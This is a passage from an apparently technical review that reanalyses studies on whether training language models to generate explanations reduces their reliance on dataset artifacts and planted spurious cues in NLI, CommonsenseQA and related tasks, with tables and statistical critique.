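Most of the changes for BART and GPT-2 are small improvements. Seven of the 20 changes in robustness are more than twice their standard error. Six of these are gains, including four in BART-large, and the seventh is T5-large's loss on HANS.

Some of the gain also comes from better performance on the task in general. BART-large improved by 1.56 points on the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong and by 1.05 points on the ordinary test set, so only about half a point is specific to the harder items. In the other three models, the difference between accuracy on the harder items and accuracy on the ordinary test set grew slightly. The gap between easy and hard items is less sensitive to a general gain in accuracy, and it changed by less than two standard errors in all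 four models.

Ross and colleagues report that with more training data, training on explanations made every model except BART-large less robust on at least some of the three measures taken from SNLI's own test set. BART-base also lost accuracy on HANS. They don't establish why more data reverses the effect. One possibility is that a model with few examples still needs help finding useful features, while a model with 100,000 labels can find them without explanations, so learning to write explanations is only an added burden.

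T5 doesn't fit this pattern. Both versions did worse on HANS with rationales at every data size, yet T5-large's gap between easy and hard items shrank at 5,000 examples or more. Ross and colleagues speculate that the difference has to do with pretraining, though they don't know why pretraining would matter. BART learned to repair corrupted text and GPT-2 learned to predict the next word, while their version of T5 was trained first to repair text and then to predict the next word.

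Within each family, the larger model generally benefited more or was harmed less. BART-large avoided the losses that BART-base had with more data, and GPT-2 large gained more than GPT-2 medium at every training-set size except 2,500. But each family has only two model sizes, and in the table, BART-base improved more than BART-large on HANS and on the gap. Across families, model size had no noticeable effect. For example, T5-large has more parameters than BART-large but benefited less.

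### How much of this is noise

Scores on HANS are especially hard to interpret at 1,000 examples. A model that always answers "entailment" gets exactly 50%, the same as chance, and all four label-only models in the table score between 50% and 53%. A model could therefore switch from relying on word overlap to guessing without changing its overall score. Separate scores for the items where the heuristic is right and those where it is wrong would reveal the switch, but Ross and colleagues give only the total. BART-large's gain of 0.44 points is about 130 of the 30,000 items. Shuffled rationales raised T5-large's HANS score by three points even though they made it worse at the task itself, so a small gain on HANS is poor evidence of better reasoning.

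The problem with the new subsets is their small size. The standard errors in the table reflect variation between training runs, but not chance variation in which items ended up in the subset. For a model with BART-large's accuracy, a binomial calculation gives a standard error of 2.4 points on 333 hard items and 3.7 points on 76 easy ones. The 14.7-point gap therefore has a standard error of about 4.4 points.

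The change in the gap is somewhat more certain than the gap itself, because both models answer the same items. If the two models differ in correctness on 10% of the items, the change in accuracy has a standard error of 1.7 points on the hard subset and 3.6 on the easy one, and the change in the gap has a standard error of 4.0. Averaging over five runs reduces these errors, but by less than if each run used different items. The gap changes in the table are 2 to 4 points.

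A hypothesis-only classifier gets about a third of the SNLI test set wrong, or more than 3,000 pairs, so performance on these pairs is a much more precise measure. Ross and colleagues found losses with more data on this measure, among others, so the evidence that explanations can hurt in larger settings depends less on a few hundred unusual items.

Ross and colleagues count a change as a gain or a loss if it is larger than one standard error. This threshold is lenient, since with five runs more than a third of the changes would pass it even if explanations had no effect. A single gain or loss is therefore weak evidence. The shift from gains to losses as the training set grows is better evidence, because it appears across several models and measures.

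### CommonsenseQA and its 43 artifacts

The results on CommonsenseQA are more mixed. The large versions of BART and GPT-2 generally improved with rationales. The smaller versions and both T5 models improved only sometimes, and tended to get worse when trained on all 7,598 questions. For GPT-2 large, though, more training data increased the benefit of rationales for the gap between easy and hard questions.

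At 1,000 examples, the four models with exact figures gained between 0.9 and 2.2 points on the hard subset, with standard errors of 0.8 to 1.7. The gap shrank by 2.9 points in BART-base and 1.9 in BART-large, and grew by 2.6 in GPT-2 medium and 2.4 in T5-large. Ross and colleagues conclude that self-rationalisation doesn't notably improve robustness on this task, even with little data. They suggest explanations may matter less when a dataset has fewer artifacts.

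CommonsenseQA may have almost no real artifacts. The following estimate isn't in the paper, which doesn't report how many words were tested. If a word has no real connection to the correct answer, its z will exceed 2 about 2.3% of the time, so a test of 1,890 such words would yield about 43 "artifacts" by chance. The training set has about 38,000 answer options, so it could plausibly contain 1,890 different words that occur at least five times, the minimum that Ross and colleagues required. The highest z among 1,890 unrelated words would typically be about 3.4, which is close to the highest in CommonsenseQA, 3.5 for "fountain".

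The chance rate is even higher for rare words. With five options per question, an unrelated word should appear in the correct option a fifth of the time. If it occurs only five times in all, its z exceeds 2 when three or more of those occurrences are in correct options, which happens by chance in 5.8% of cases.

With the stricter threshold of Gardner and colleagues, none of the 43 words would count as artifacts. Even "fountain" would fail if more than 43 words were tested. The correction also matters for *CKBP v2* (2023), a dataset of commonsense statements with a vocabulary of 3,852 words. *CKBP v2* reports 83 artifacts under the corrected test. A cut-off of z above 2 would be expected to add about 88 by chance alone.

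Chance artifacts are less of a problem in SNLI. Even if Ross and colleagues had tested all 28,000 words against all three labels, chance would account for about 1,900 of the 3,496 artifacts, and their frequency filter makes the real number lower. Chance also can't produce z values of 50 or 100.

CommonsenseQA should have few artifacts because of how it was built. Talmor and colleagues started from groups of concepts that have the same relation to a common source concept, and asked crowd workers to write a question that singles out each one. The right answer to one question is therefore a wrong answer to others, which makes it harder to identify the correct option from its words alone.

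The label-only models scored 10.5 to 19.9 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones, which suggests that the 43 words aren't pure noise. If they were, the two sets should be about equally difficult. This evidence is limited, because all four models answered the same 82 easy questions, which may be easy for some other reason. The hard questions are also no harder than average. BART-large got 49.0% of them right, compared with 48.3% of the whole test set. The CommonsenseQA results provide some evidence about how explanations affect accuracy, but little evidence either way about whether they reduce reliance on shortcuts.

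### Measures that disagree

Ross and colleagues also checked whether the measures agree with each other on NLI. For each pair of measures, they computed the correlation between the changes due to rationales across all settings.

The correlation between CAD and HANS was only 0.271, so one measure accounts for about 7% of the variance in the other. If each of the 36 combinations of model and data size counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.55, which is compatible with no correlation. The true correlation may also be higher than 0.271, because noise lowers correlations and HANS scores close to 50% are mostly noise.

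A study that used only one of these tests could still reach the wrong conclusion. At 1,000 examples, T5-large lost 1.13 points on HANS, which suggests that explanations make it less robust, but gained 0.62 on CAD, which suggests a slight benefit or none. The hard subsets of SNLI agreed better with both challenge sets than the challenge sets did with each other. The lowest correlation between a hard subset and a challenge set was 0.449, between the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong and HANS. If a study can use only one measure, a large hard subset is probably a better choice than either challenge set.

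Accuracy on the usual test set isn't a good substitute for robustness measures. Its correlation with them was as low as 0.496 in absolute value, so it accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in some of them. Explanations can therefore change a model's robustness in ways that test accuracy doesn't reflect.

### Transfer to other datasets

Camburu and colleagues had already tested whether explanations help a model on unfamiliar data. They trained their label-first recurrent network on all of SNLI, then ran it without further training on MNLI and on SICK-E, another NLI dataset. The explanations made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 57.16% with them and 57.00% without them on MNLI, and 53.54% with them and 53.27% without them on SICK-E. Both differences are well within the variation between the five runs.

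A third network in the same experiment learned to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of an explanation. It scored 55.38% on MNLI, 1.6 points below the label-only network. Learning to write text seems to have lowered accuracy, as expected from the argument about limited capacity, and the content of the explanations may have offset this loss.

The explanations themselves transferred badly. Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 explanations in each test set, counting only items with a correct label. About 31% were correct on SICK-E and 2% on MNLI, where most were nonsense or off topic. If the network had learned to recognise reasons only in photo captions, little of what it learned would transfer. MNLI is also a weak test of reliance on shortcuts, since it shares some of SNLI's artifacts.

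Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained models on HANS itself. They wrote an explanation template for each of its sentence templates and gave the models 1 to 16 examples of each, at most about 1,500 in total. One BERT-based model wrote an explanation, and a second predicted the label from the explanation and the original sentences. A model trained only on labels did better in every test, whether the vocabulary and templates were familiar or new.

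This result may not contradict the finding that explanations help when data are scarce, because the design is different. In Zhou and Tan's design, unlike in label-first models, a bad explanation can affect the label, and many explanations were bad. When the sentences contained new vocabulary, 99% of the explanations from the plain BERT model mentioned people or places that weren't in the input. Accuracy rose sharply when the second model received the correct explanations instead. Bad explanations therefore caused most of the failure, which provides little evidence about whether learning to explain improves the features that a model uses for its labels.

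More recent work uses larger models but doesn't compare them with models trained on labels alone. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 704 self-rationalising versions of T5-large or OLMo-7B, which has about ten times as many parameters. They trained on e-SNLI or on e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations by GPT-3, and tested on 19 other datasets. T5-large trained on all of e-SNLI scored 63.7% on HANS. OLMo-7B trained on 128 e-FEVER examples per label scored 68.6%.

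The choice of training data made a large difference. On SICK, T5-large scored 82.4% after training on e-FEVER but 57.1% after training on e-SNLI, hardly better than always giving the most common label (56.9%). This 25-point gap is far larger than any effect of explanations in Ross and colleagues' 1,000-example results. Yang and colleagues report no results for models trained on labels alone, so their scores can't show whether the explanations helped, but they do show that a model can learn to explain its labels and still do poorly on HANS.

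## Tests with planted cues and constructed explanations

Researchers have to estimate which natural artifacts a model has learned and how strong those cues are, but they know both when they plant a cue themselves. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, planted cues in four tasks and found that explanations could undo most of the damage, at least in large models. Ross and colleagues found small gains that often turned into losses. The two studies used cues of very different strength, mostly models of different sizes, and different measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

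### Planting a cue by choosing the training examples

All four tasks have two possible answers and come with human explanations. In e-SNLI, the model only has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis. In CREAK, it decides whether a claim is true, for example that the Liberty Bell's crack sets it apart from other famous bells. In ComVE, it picks the more sensible of two sentences, one of which might describe a woman putting on a snowsuit before jumping into a pool. In SBIC, it decides whether a social media post is offensive.

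Ludan and colleagues planted cues without editing any text. They selected 500 examples that had one label and contained the cue, and 500 that had the other label and lacked it, so the cue predicted the label perfectly in training. The 500 test examples came from the original data, where cue and label are mostly unrelated. Four cues were common to all tasks:

- sentence length (the input is longer than the median)
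- present tense (the first verb is in the present tense)
- plural noun (the first noun is plural)
- embedding cluster (a program turns each input into a vector and sorts the vectors into two groups, and the cue is membership in one of them).

People would have trouble noticing the last one. The explanations stay as accurate as before because each example keeps its original text, label and explanation.

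The self-rationalising models wrote the explanation before the label, the reverse of the order Ross and colleagues used. The seven pretrained models ranged in size from BART-base, with 110 million parameters, to Davinci, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion.

### Two measures, worked out for one cue

The accuracy drop compares two models on the same test set. One was trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and the other on 1,000 examples with the planted cue:

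accuracy drop = accuracy after ordinary training − accuracy after training with the cue

(Ludan and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their drops are negative.) Each method has its own baseline, so the drop for self-rationalising models is relative to a self-rationalising model, even if that model is worse than the label-only one.

The prediction-feature correlation is a Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. Let a and b be the numbers of test items that contain the cue, where a counts those to which the model gives the label that went with the cue in training, and b counts the rest. Let c and d be the same two numbers for items without the cue. Then

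correlation = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

It is 1 if the model always follows the cue and 0 if its predictions are unrelated to the cue.

For the embedding cluster on e-SNLI, the label-only Davinci model scored 91.6% after ordinary training and 70.6% after training with the cue, a drop of 21.0 points. With explanations, it scored 89.2% both times. The correlation between the cue and the model's answers was 0.595 for the label-only model and 0.147 with explanations. If half the test items contain the cue and the model gives each answer half the time, these correlations mean that the label-only model answered "entailment" for about 80% of the pairs with the cue and 20% of those without it, compared with about 57% and 43% with explanations.

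Accuracy and the correlation between the cue and the model's predictions can also be used to estimate where the errors were, which the paper doesn't report. When the labels and cues are evenly balanced and unrelated to each other, overall accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on items where the cue points to the right label and its accuracy on items where the cue misleads. The correlation is the first accuracy minus the second. By this calculation, the label-only model got nearly every item right when the cue was right and about 41% when it was misleading. With explanations, the model got about 97% and 82%, so its accuracy roughly doubled on the misleading items, which matter most here.

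### Results for Davinci

The first number in each cell is for the label-only model, and the second is for the model with explanations. The results with a planted cue are averages over the four cues.

| Task | Accuracy, no planted cue | Accuracy, planted cue | Accuracy drop | Prediction-feature correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0 / 95.6 | 91.9 / 91.7 | 5.1 / 3.9 | 0.14 / 0.10 |
| CREAK | 84.2 / 85.0 | 69.1 / 79.1 | 15.1 / 6.0 | 0.54 / 0.23 |
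| e-SNLI | 91.6 / 89.2 | 71.4 / 84.4 | 20.3 / 4.9 | 0.49 / 0.18 |
| SBIC | 79.0 / 75.0 | 68.4 / 70.8 | 10.6 / 4.2 | 0.37 / 0.29 |

Explanations reduced the accuracy drop from planted cues by 15.4 points on e-SNLI, 9.1 on CREAK, 6.4 on SBIC and 1.2 on ComVE. Without a planted cue, they lowered accuracy by an average of 1.75 points. Explanations written by a model worked almost as well as human ones, and even mismatched explanations helped a little.

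Some of the published numbers conflict. Ludan and colleagues give the improvement on CREAK as 11.3 points in the text of their results section but 9.1 in the abstract, which matches their table. For SBIC, the published averages don't match the results for the individual cues, so the row above uses averages recalculated from those results. This matters most for the correlation after training with explanations, which is 0.29 instead of the published 0.16. The reduction in correlation on SBIC is therefore about 0.09, less than half the published reduction.

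Explanations helped most where the label-only model relied on the cue. The label-only model's correlation with the cue averaged 0.470 in settings where the model trained with explanations was more accurate, and 0.128 in settings where it was less accurate. Ludan and colleagues suggest that when a model hasn't learned to rely on the cue, explanations have no such reliance to correct and only add to what the model has to learn. But part of the pattern would probably appear even if explanations had no effect, because a label-only model that happens to pick up the cue in one training run has both a high correlation and low accuracy, so almost any other model will beat it.

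### How much a test set of 500 items can show

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 items, that is 2.0 points at an accuracy of 70% and 1.0 at 95%. Comparing two accuracy drops involves four accuracies, each with its own sampling error. For the embedding cluster on e-SNLI, the difference of 21.0 points has a standard error of about 3.1 if the four errors are independent, so sampling error can't explain it.

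The average gain of 1.2 points on ComVE reflects a smaller drop in accuracy, which comes entirely from the lower starting point of the model trained with explanations. Without planted cues, that model scored 95.6%, and the model trained without explanations scored 97.0%. With planted cues, the two kinds of model were equally accurate. The gap in starting accuracy amounts to seven test items and has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

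The same calculation for each of the 16 combinations of task and cue gives eight improvements of more than two standard errors: all four cues on e-SNLI, sentence length and embedding cluster on CREAK, embedding cluster on ComVE, and plural noun on SBIC. The SBIC result looks like luck, because the model with explanations scored 80.6% after training with the plural-noun cue and only 75.0% after ordinary training, and there is no good reason for a planted shortcut to make a model better.

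Results also vary between training runs, and Ludan and colleagues don't report by how much. However, some settings appear in more than one of their tables with different results, presumably because they retrained the models. For the embedding cluster on e-SNLI, one table has 70.6% without explanations and 89.2% with them, and another has 61.4% and 79.8%. Both scores are about nine points lower in the second table, but the advantage of explanations is almost the same. For present tense on e-SNLI, the label-only score is 76.0% in one table and 85.8% in another, and the advantage shrinks from 10.6 points to 2.2. A gain of a few points in a single setting is therefore weak evidence, even if it exceeds the sampling error. The large gains for the embedding cluster on e-SNLI are much stronger evidence.

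### Offensive posts

On SBIC, explanations helped little against the strongest cues. After training with the sentence-length cue, the model scored 50.4% without explanations and 53.4% with them, both close to guessing. The correlations were 0.770 without explanations and 0.670 with them.

Explanations did no better against username mentions, a cue that Ludan and colleagues planted only on SBIC. In the paper's opening example, a harmless post about a film mentions a username. The label-only model calls the post offensive, while the model with explanations gets it right. Over the whole test set, however, both models followed the cue almost every time. The label-only model had a correlation of 0.991 with the cue and an accuracy of 42.6%, while the model with explanations had a correlation of 0.915 and an accuracy of 38.3%.

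Ludan and colleagues suggest that this cue is unusually easy to pick up because the model only needs to detect an "@". But a few common words are also easy to detect, and when the cue on e-SNLI was a premise containing words like "woman" or "girl", explanations raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6% and reduced the correlation from 0.684 to 0.080.

The explanations themselves may be the reason for the weak results on SBIC. In the film example, the model's explanation is that the post "does not imply anything offensive". If most harmless posts in SBIC have an explanation like this, half of the training set has nearly the same one. In the toy case with mammals and birds, a shortcut carried no penalty when a class had only one possible reason. A model trained on SBIC could likewise write the stock sentence whenever a post has no "@" and then give the matching label. Ludan and colleagues didn't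 test this.

Correlations on SBIC are also harder to interpret, because some of the cues are related to the labels in the original data. Membership in the embedding cluster correlates with offensiveness at 0.378 in the ordinary training set. A perfect classifier would show about the same correlation, so the 0.430 of the label-only model and the 0.363 of the model with explanations are both close to ideal. For sentence length, the natural correlation is −0.226, so 0.670 is further from ideal than it would be if the natural correlation were zero.

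### Smaller models

Ludan and colleagues list the smaller GPT-3 models at 2.7 billion (Ada), 6.7 billion (Babbage) and 13 billion parameters (Curie). OpenAI hadn't announced these sizes, and the real sizes are probably smaller. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, compared the models' benchmark scores with those in the original GPT-3 paper and found close matches at 350 million for Ada, 1.3 billion for Babbage and 6.7 billion for Curie. In the forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a user quotes a list from OpenAI that also gives 6.7 billion for Curie, and 1 billion for Babbage.

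The next table uses EleutherAI's estimates. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, and all values are averages over the four tasks, recalculated from the individual results.

| Model | Parameters | Change from explanations, no planted cue | Change from explanations, planted cue | Correlation, label-only → with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 110 million | −20.9 | −6.2 | 0.66 → 0.50 |
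| T5-base | 220 million | −19.0 | −12.3 | 0.49 → 0.31 |
| Ada | about 350 million | −13.2 | +1.8 | 0.73 → 0.61 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | −5.4 | +0.5 | 0.49 → 0.30 |
| Babbage | about 1.3 billion | −6.4 | +5.1 | 0.68 → 0.51 |
| Curie | about 6.7 billion | −5.1 | +8.4 | 0.56 → 0.33 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | −1.8 | +6.3 | 0.39 → 0.20 |

Ludan and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from explanations. The gains in accuracy do grow with model size up to Curie. By these figures Curie gained more than Davinci, although Ludan and colleagues write that it gained 95% as much. But the correlation with the cue fell by a similar amount in every model, between 0.12 and 0.23. Model size makes the most difference to how much accuracy is lost when there is no planted cue. Ada lost 13.2 points, which cancels most of the benefit of relying less on the cue.

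BART-base's results on e-SNLI show why accuracy drop can mislead as a measure of robustness. Without explanations, the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to an average of 55.0%, a drop of 30.6 points. With explanations, it fell from 46.2% to 44.1%, a drop of 2.1 points. By this measure explanations made BART-base far more robust, but both of its scores with explanations were below the 50% expected from random guessing. Ludan and colleagues note these low scores but don't explain how a model can do worse than guessing. One possible reason is that some outputs ended without a usable label and were counted as errors.

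Ross and colleagues also trained BART-base on 1,000 e-SNLI examples, but explanations raised its ordinary accuracy by 0.21 points, whereas in Ludan and colleagues' experiment they lowered it by 39.4. Their models gave the label first, so a bad explanation couldn't affect it. Ross and colleagues also trained for longer, allowing up to 50 passes over the data, and they tried three learning rates and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. Ludan and colleagues stopped after four passes and used a fixed learning rate. Four passes may be too few for a small model to learn to write explanations, and a rationale-first model has to write one before it can answer.

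The OPT results have a similar problem. On some tasks, Ludan and colleagues trained the label-only version with a different learning rate or number of passes over the training data than the version with explanations, so the explanations aren't the only difference between them.

### How strong the cue has to be

Because a cue that predicts the label perfectly is an extreme case, Ludan and colleagues repeated the experiment on e-SNLI with weaker versions of the embedding-cluster cue. They measured the cue's strength by its correlation with the label in the training data. At a strength of 0.8, for instance, 90% of the entailment pairs contain the cue and 10% of the others do, so 100 of the 1,000 examples contradict the shortcut. They also trained models on 4,000 examples. The table gives Davinci's accuracy in percent, with the label-only model first.

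| Strength of the cue | Counterexamples per 1,000 | 1,000 training examples | 4,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 91.4 / 86.8 | 94.4 / 89.8 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 85.8 / 82.8 | 90.8 / 90.6 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 84.2 / 87.0 | 88.4 / 89.8 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 81.0 / 86.8 | 83.2 / 91.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 61.4 / 79.8 | 58.8 / 87.6 |

Ludan and colleagues write that explanations start to help above a cue strength of 0.8. In their table, accuracy is already higher with explanations at 0.8 and lower at 0.6, but both differences are about three points with a standard error of more than two, so the point where explanations start to help could be anywhere in this region. With weak cues, explanations made the model less accurate.

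A few counterexamples were as effective as explanations. Replacing 50 of the 1,000 examples with counterexamples, which lowered the strength from 1.0 to 0.9, raised the label-only model's score from 61.4% to 81.0%. Adding explanations to all 1,000 examples instead, with the strength still at 1.0, raised the score to 79.8%.

Counterexamples also helped some models after training. Ludan and colleagues took label-only models trained on e-SNLI with a perfect cue and prompted them with ten labelled examples that didn't follow the cue. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.8%, but only to 74.4% when the examples included explanations. The ten examples made almost no difference when the cue was the embedding cluster.

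The amount of training data mattered mainly when the cue was perfect. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 examples increased the advantage of explanations from 18.4 to 28.8 points at full strength, and changed it by less than three points at the other strengths. The present-tense cue on ComVE shows why. It hardly affected the label-only model with 1,000 examples, when the model scored 93.6%, but with 4,000 examples accuracy fell to 81.6%. With explanations, the model scored 94.8%. (To save money, Ludan and colleagues went through the 4,000 examples once instead of four times, and they changed the learning rate.)

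Ross and colleagues found the opposite trend, with explanations becoming less useful as the amount of data grew. But the added data differed between the two studies. When the cue predicts the label perfectly, every additional example fits the shortcut. In a natural dataset, additional examples include more counterexamples, so the model may learn from the labels alone not to rely on the cue.

Natural cues are also much weaker than the planted ones. In SNLI, a premise that contains every word of the hypothesis almost guarantees entailment, but fewer than a tenth of entailment pairs have this overlap, so its correlation with the entailment label is only about 0.24. The phrase "nobody is" always goes with contradiction, but its correlation with that label is about 0.08. A classifier that combined all the cues in the hypothesis reached 67% accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5 with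 the labels. All of these correlations are below the level at which explanations began to help Davinci.

If natural artifacts acted like one weak planted cue, we would therefore expect explanations to have little effect on robustness or to reduce it slightly. They may not act that way, because a real dataset has thousands of weak cues, and Ludan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test several at once. Their "no cue" condition on e-SNLI also still contains SNLI's natural artifacts in both training and test data, so the label-only model's 2.4-point lead there could partly come from using those artifacts.

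### Constructed explanations for HANS

Zhou and Tan constructed the explanations instead of the cue, writing one explanation template for each of 118 sentence templates from HANS. For example, for the premise "the psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist" and the hypothesis "the psychologist saw the essayist", the explanation is that the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist. Some explanations for non-entailment contain the phrase "we do not know", which never occurs in explanations for entailment.

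These explanations are always correct and often come close to stating the label, but the pipeline, whose second model received both the generated explanation and the original sentences, always did worse than a label-only model. The explanations' BLEU scores did not indicate this problem. BLEU, a standard quality measure, uses a scale from 0 to 100 to rate how many words and short phrases a generated text shares with a reference text. With 16 training examples per template, the generated explanations scored above 90 when both the templates and the vocabulary were familiar, and above 60 when only the vocabulary was. With new vocabulary, the score for plain BERT could fall to around 20, but models that had first trained on e-SNLI stayed above 40. For comparison, the same kind of generator scored 33 on e-SNLI itself, close to the best published result at the time.

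Matching a template's fixed wording raises an explanation's BLEU score, but the label depends on who did what to whom. For example, the test premise "the chaplains near the singer needed the author" entails that the chaplains needed the author. Plain BERT wrote an explanation about psychologists, a musician and some strategists, ending with "we do not know whether the illustrators helped the writer". The explanation names the wrong people, and "we do not know whether" indicates the wrong label. Nearly all of plain BERT's explanations for sentences with unfamiliar vocabulary named people or places that weren't in the input. Training BERT on e-SNLI beforehand reduced this share to about 60%.

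Zhou and Tan report that whenever a generated explanation contained "we do not know", the correct explanation did too. This can't be true in all of their conditions, because the chaplains example contradicts it. They also found that the models often omitted the phrase where it belonged, especially with new templates.

Accuracy rose sharply when the pipeline's second model received the correct explanations, so the hard part seems to be learning to write them from so few examples. Ludan and colleagues' small rationale-first models may have failed for the same reason.

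Bad explanations can't be the only cause, however, because the pipeline also did worse on familiar templates and vocabulary, where its explanations were nearly perfect. The second model reached its best validation score so quickly that Zhou and Tan trained it for only 200 steps, compared with 1,000 for the label-only model. It may have learned to predict the label from the explanation without learning much about the sentences.

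### Reconciling the results

A third study shows that output order and the amount of data can't fully explain why Ross and colleagues got worse results than Ludan and colleagues. In *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned six models to give the label first, as Ross and colleagues did. They used a third of e-SNLI (about 180,000 pairs) and a third of ANLI, an NLI dataset whose annotators wrote examples that existing models got wrong.

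In the tests by Kavumba and colleagues, explanations raised BART-base from 88.7% to 92.1% on ordinary SNLI items and from 78.1% to 84.3% on those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Ross and colleagues had found that explanations lowered BART-base's accuracy on the same hard items when it had more training data. If that pattern held, most models would lose accuracy with as much data as Kavumba and colleagues used. All six of their models also improved on CAD, though T0, the largest, gained only about one point. Results on HANS were mixed. On one of its three heuristics, BART-large rose from 22.4% to 63.8%, while the 3-billion-parameter T5 fell from 38.6% to 17.1%.

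Kavumba and colleagues also trained models on the hypotheses alone. The label-only model scored 63.7%, and the model with explanations scored 33.1%, which is chance. They conclude that explanations keep a model from exploiting cues. But a model that sees only the hypothesis can predict the label only from the cues, and training rewards using them whether the model outputs a label alone or a label followed by an explanation. The model with explanations could just as well have scored at chance because it failed to learn the task, and a model that receives both the premise and the hypothesis might still use the cues.

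| | Ross and colleagues | Ludan and colleagues | Kavumba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output order | label first | explanation first | label first |
| Training examples | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1,000, or 4,000 in a few settings | a third of e-SNLI and of ANLI |
| Cues | natural, many and weak | planted, one at a time, mostly perfect | natural |
| Parameters | 140 to 774 million | 110 million to 175 billion | 60 million to 11 billion |
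| Main measures | accuracy on hard items and challenge sets, gap between easy and hard items | accuracy drop, correlation with the cue | accuracy on hard items and challenge sets |
| Effect of explanations | small gains with little data, frequent losses with more | large gains in large models, lower accuracy in the smallest | gains on most tests, mixed on HANS |

The data of Ross and colleagues and Ludan and colleagues conflict less than their headline results suggest. Ludan and colleagues trained mainly on 1,000 examples, and at that size Ross and colleagues also found more gains than losses on NLI. The gains were a point or two for Ross and colleagues and 13 points on e-SNLI for Ludan and colleagues, but the two studies used different cues. When Ludan and colleagues weakened their cue, most of the gain disappeared.

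The choice of measure accounts for some of the remaining conflict. Ross and colleagues mostly compare accuracy on data where cues don't help. In Ludan and colleagues' experiments, explanations lowered this accuracy for BART-base and T5-base and raised it by only 1.8 points for Ada. These are the three models closest in size to those Ross and colleagues tested, if EleutherAI's estimate of Ada's size is right. The large gains in accuracy came from models with more than a billion parameters, which Ross and colleagues didn't test.

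Output order is the most important difference that these studies don't isolate, since none of them trained both label-first and rationale-first models on the same planted cue. If a large label-first model also resisted a perfect cue, that would mean learning to explain had changed the features it uses to choose the label. If only the rationale-first model resisted it, the benefit would come from writing the explanation before the label.

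Cue strength and data size are also hard to separate. Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of only one cue, on one task and with one model, and never used more than 4,000 examples, so their results don't cover the larger training sets on which Ross and colleagues found most of the losses. The effect of model size is hard to separate from that of the training procedure, because only the GPT-3 models were trained through OpenAI's service with its default settings.

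The disagreement between Ross and colleagues and Kavumba and colleagues is harder to explain, since both used label-first models and natural artifacts. Kavumba and colleagues had their models answer "yes" or "no" before giving the exact label, but in their own tests this step raised accuracy by only about one point, with or without explanations. They also added ANLI to the training data, but that can't fully account for the disagreement either, because explanations also helped models that they trained on 20,000 e-SNLI pairs without ANLI. Ross and colleagues trained on every example both with and without its rationale. This is unlikely to be the reason for their worse results, because in their first trials it gave better accuracy and robustness than training with rationales alone.

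## How much the quality of the explanations matters

If explanations make a model more robust because they state the reasons for its labels, attaching them to the wrong examples should remove the benefit. Ross et al. and Ludan et al. both tested this, and their results seem to conflict. In Ross et al.'s tests on natural artifacts, models trained with mismatched explanations mostly did worse than models trained without explanations. In Ludan et al.'s tests with planted cues, mismatched explanations still gave a little over a quarter of the benefit of correctly matched ones.

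### Explanations attached to the wrong example

Ross and colleagues tested the regularisation hypothesis, that any extra text should help, by shuffling the rationales of 1,000 e-SNLI training examples and retraining four models. The table shows the change from label-only training, in percentage points with standard errors.

| Shuffled rationales | BART-base | BART-large | GPT-2 medium | T5-large |
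|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | −4.71 ± 0.83 | −0.59 ± 0.37 | −1.97 ± 0.75 | −0.67 ± 0.41 |
| CAD | −5.60 ± 1.11 | −2.11 ± 0.45 | −2.45 ± 0.95 | −0.23 ± 0.18 |
| Items a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | −5.60 ± 1.05 | −1.81 ± 0.50 | −3.72 ± 1.46 | −0.75 ± 0.70 |
| New hard subset | −4.40 ± 1.52 | −2.51 ± 1.60 | 0.00 ± 3.09 | −2.62 ± 1.25 |

With shuffled rationales, 15 of the 16 changes are losses and the other is zero, whereas true rationales mostly produced small gains. On the new hard subset, BART-large gained 2.04 points with true rationales and lost 2.51 with shuffled ones. This difference of 4.55 points has a standard error of about 1.8, so it could still be partly luck. The evidence is clearer on CAD, where the difference for the same model is 3.86 points with a standard error of less than 0.6. Only HANS scores tended to rise with shuffled rationales, and they were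 so close to 50% that the rise means little.

Ludan and colleagues permuted explanations only among examples with the same label, so a false claim received another false claim's explanation. They tested Davinci on two tasks with three planted cues each. Each cell in the table lists three numbers, in order, for the label-only model, the model with true explanations and the model with permuted ones.

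| Task and cue | Accuracy (%) | Correlation of predictions with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| CREAK, sentence length | 60.4 / 80.2 / 67.6 | 0.847 / 0.325 / 0.457 |
| CREAK, present tense | 74.6 / 80.2 / 75.4 | 0.305 / 0.146 / 0.319 |
| CREAK, embedding cluster | 69.2 / 78.6 / 74.8 | 0.563 / 0.288 / −0.427 |
| e-SNLI, sentence length | 69.8 / 76.2 / 72.2 | 0.467 / 0.291 / 0.382 |
| e-SNLI, present tense | 85.8 / 88.0 / 80.2 | 0.217 / 0.143 / 0.322 |
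| e-SNLI, embedding cluster | 70.6 / 88.6 / 77.4 | 0.595 / 0.141 / −0.303 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 2.85 points with permuted explanations and 10.25 points with true ones. The smaller gain is fragile because it averages changes that range from −5.6 to +7.2 points. The only loss was for the present-tense cue on e-SNLI, where the label-only model scored 85.8% in this experiment but 76.0% in the paper's main results. Using 76.0% instead would raise the average gain from permuted explanations to 4.5 points.

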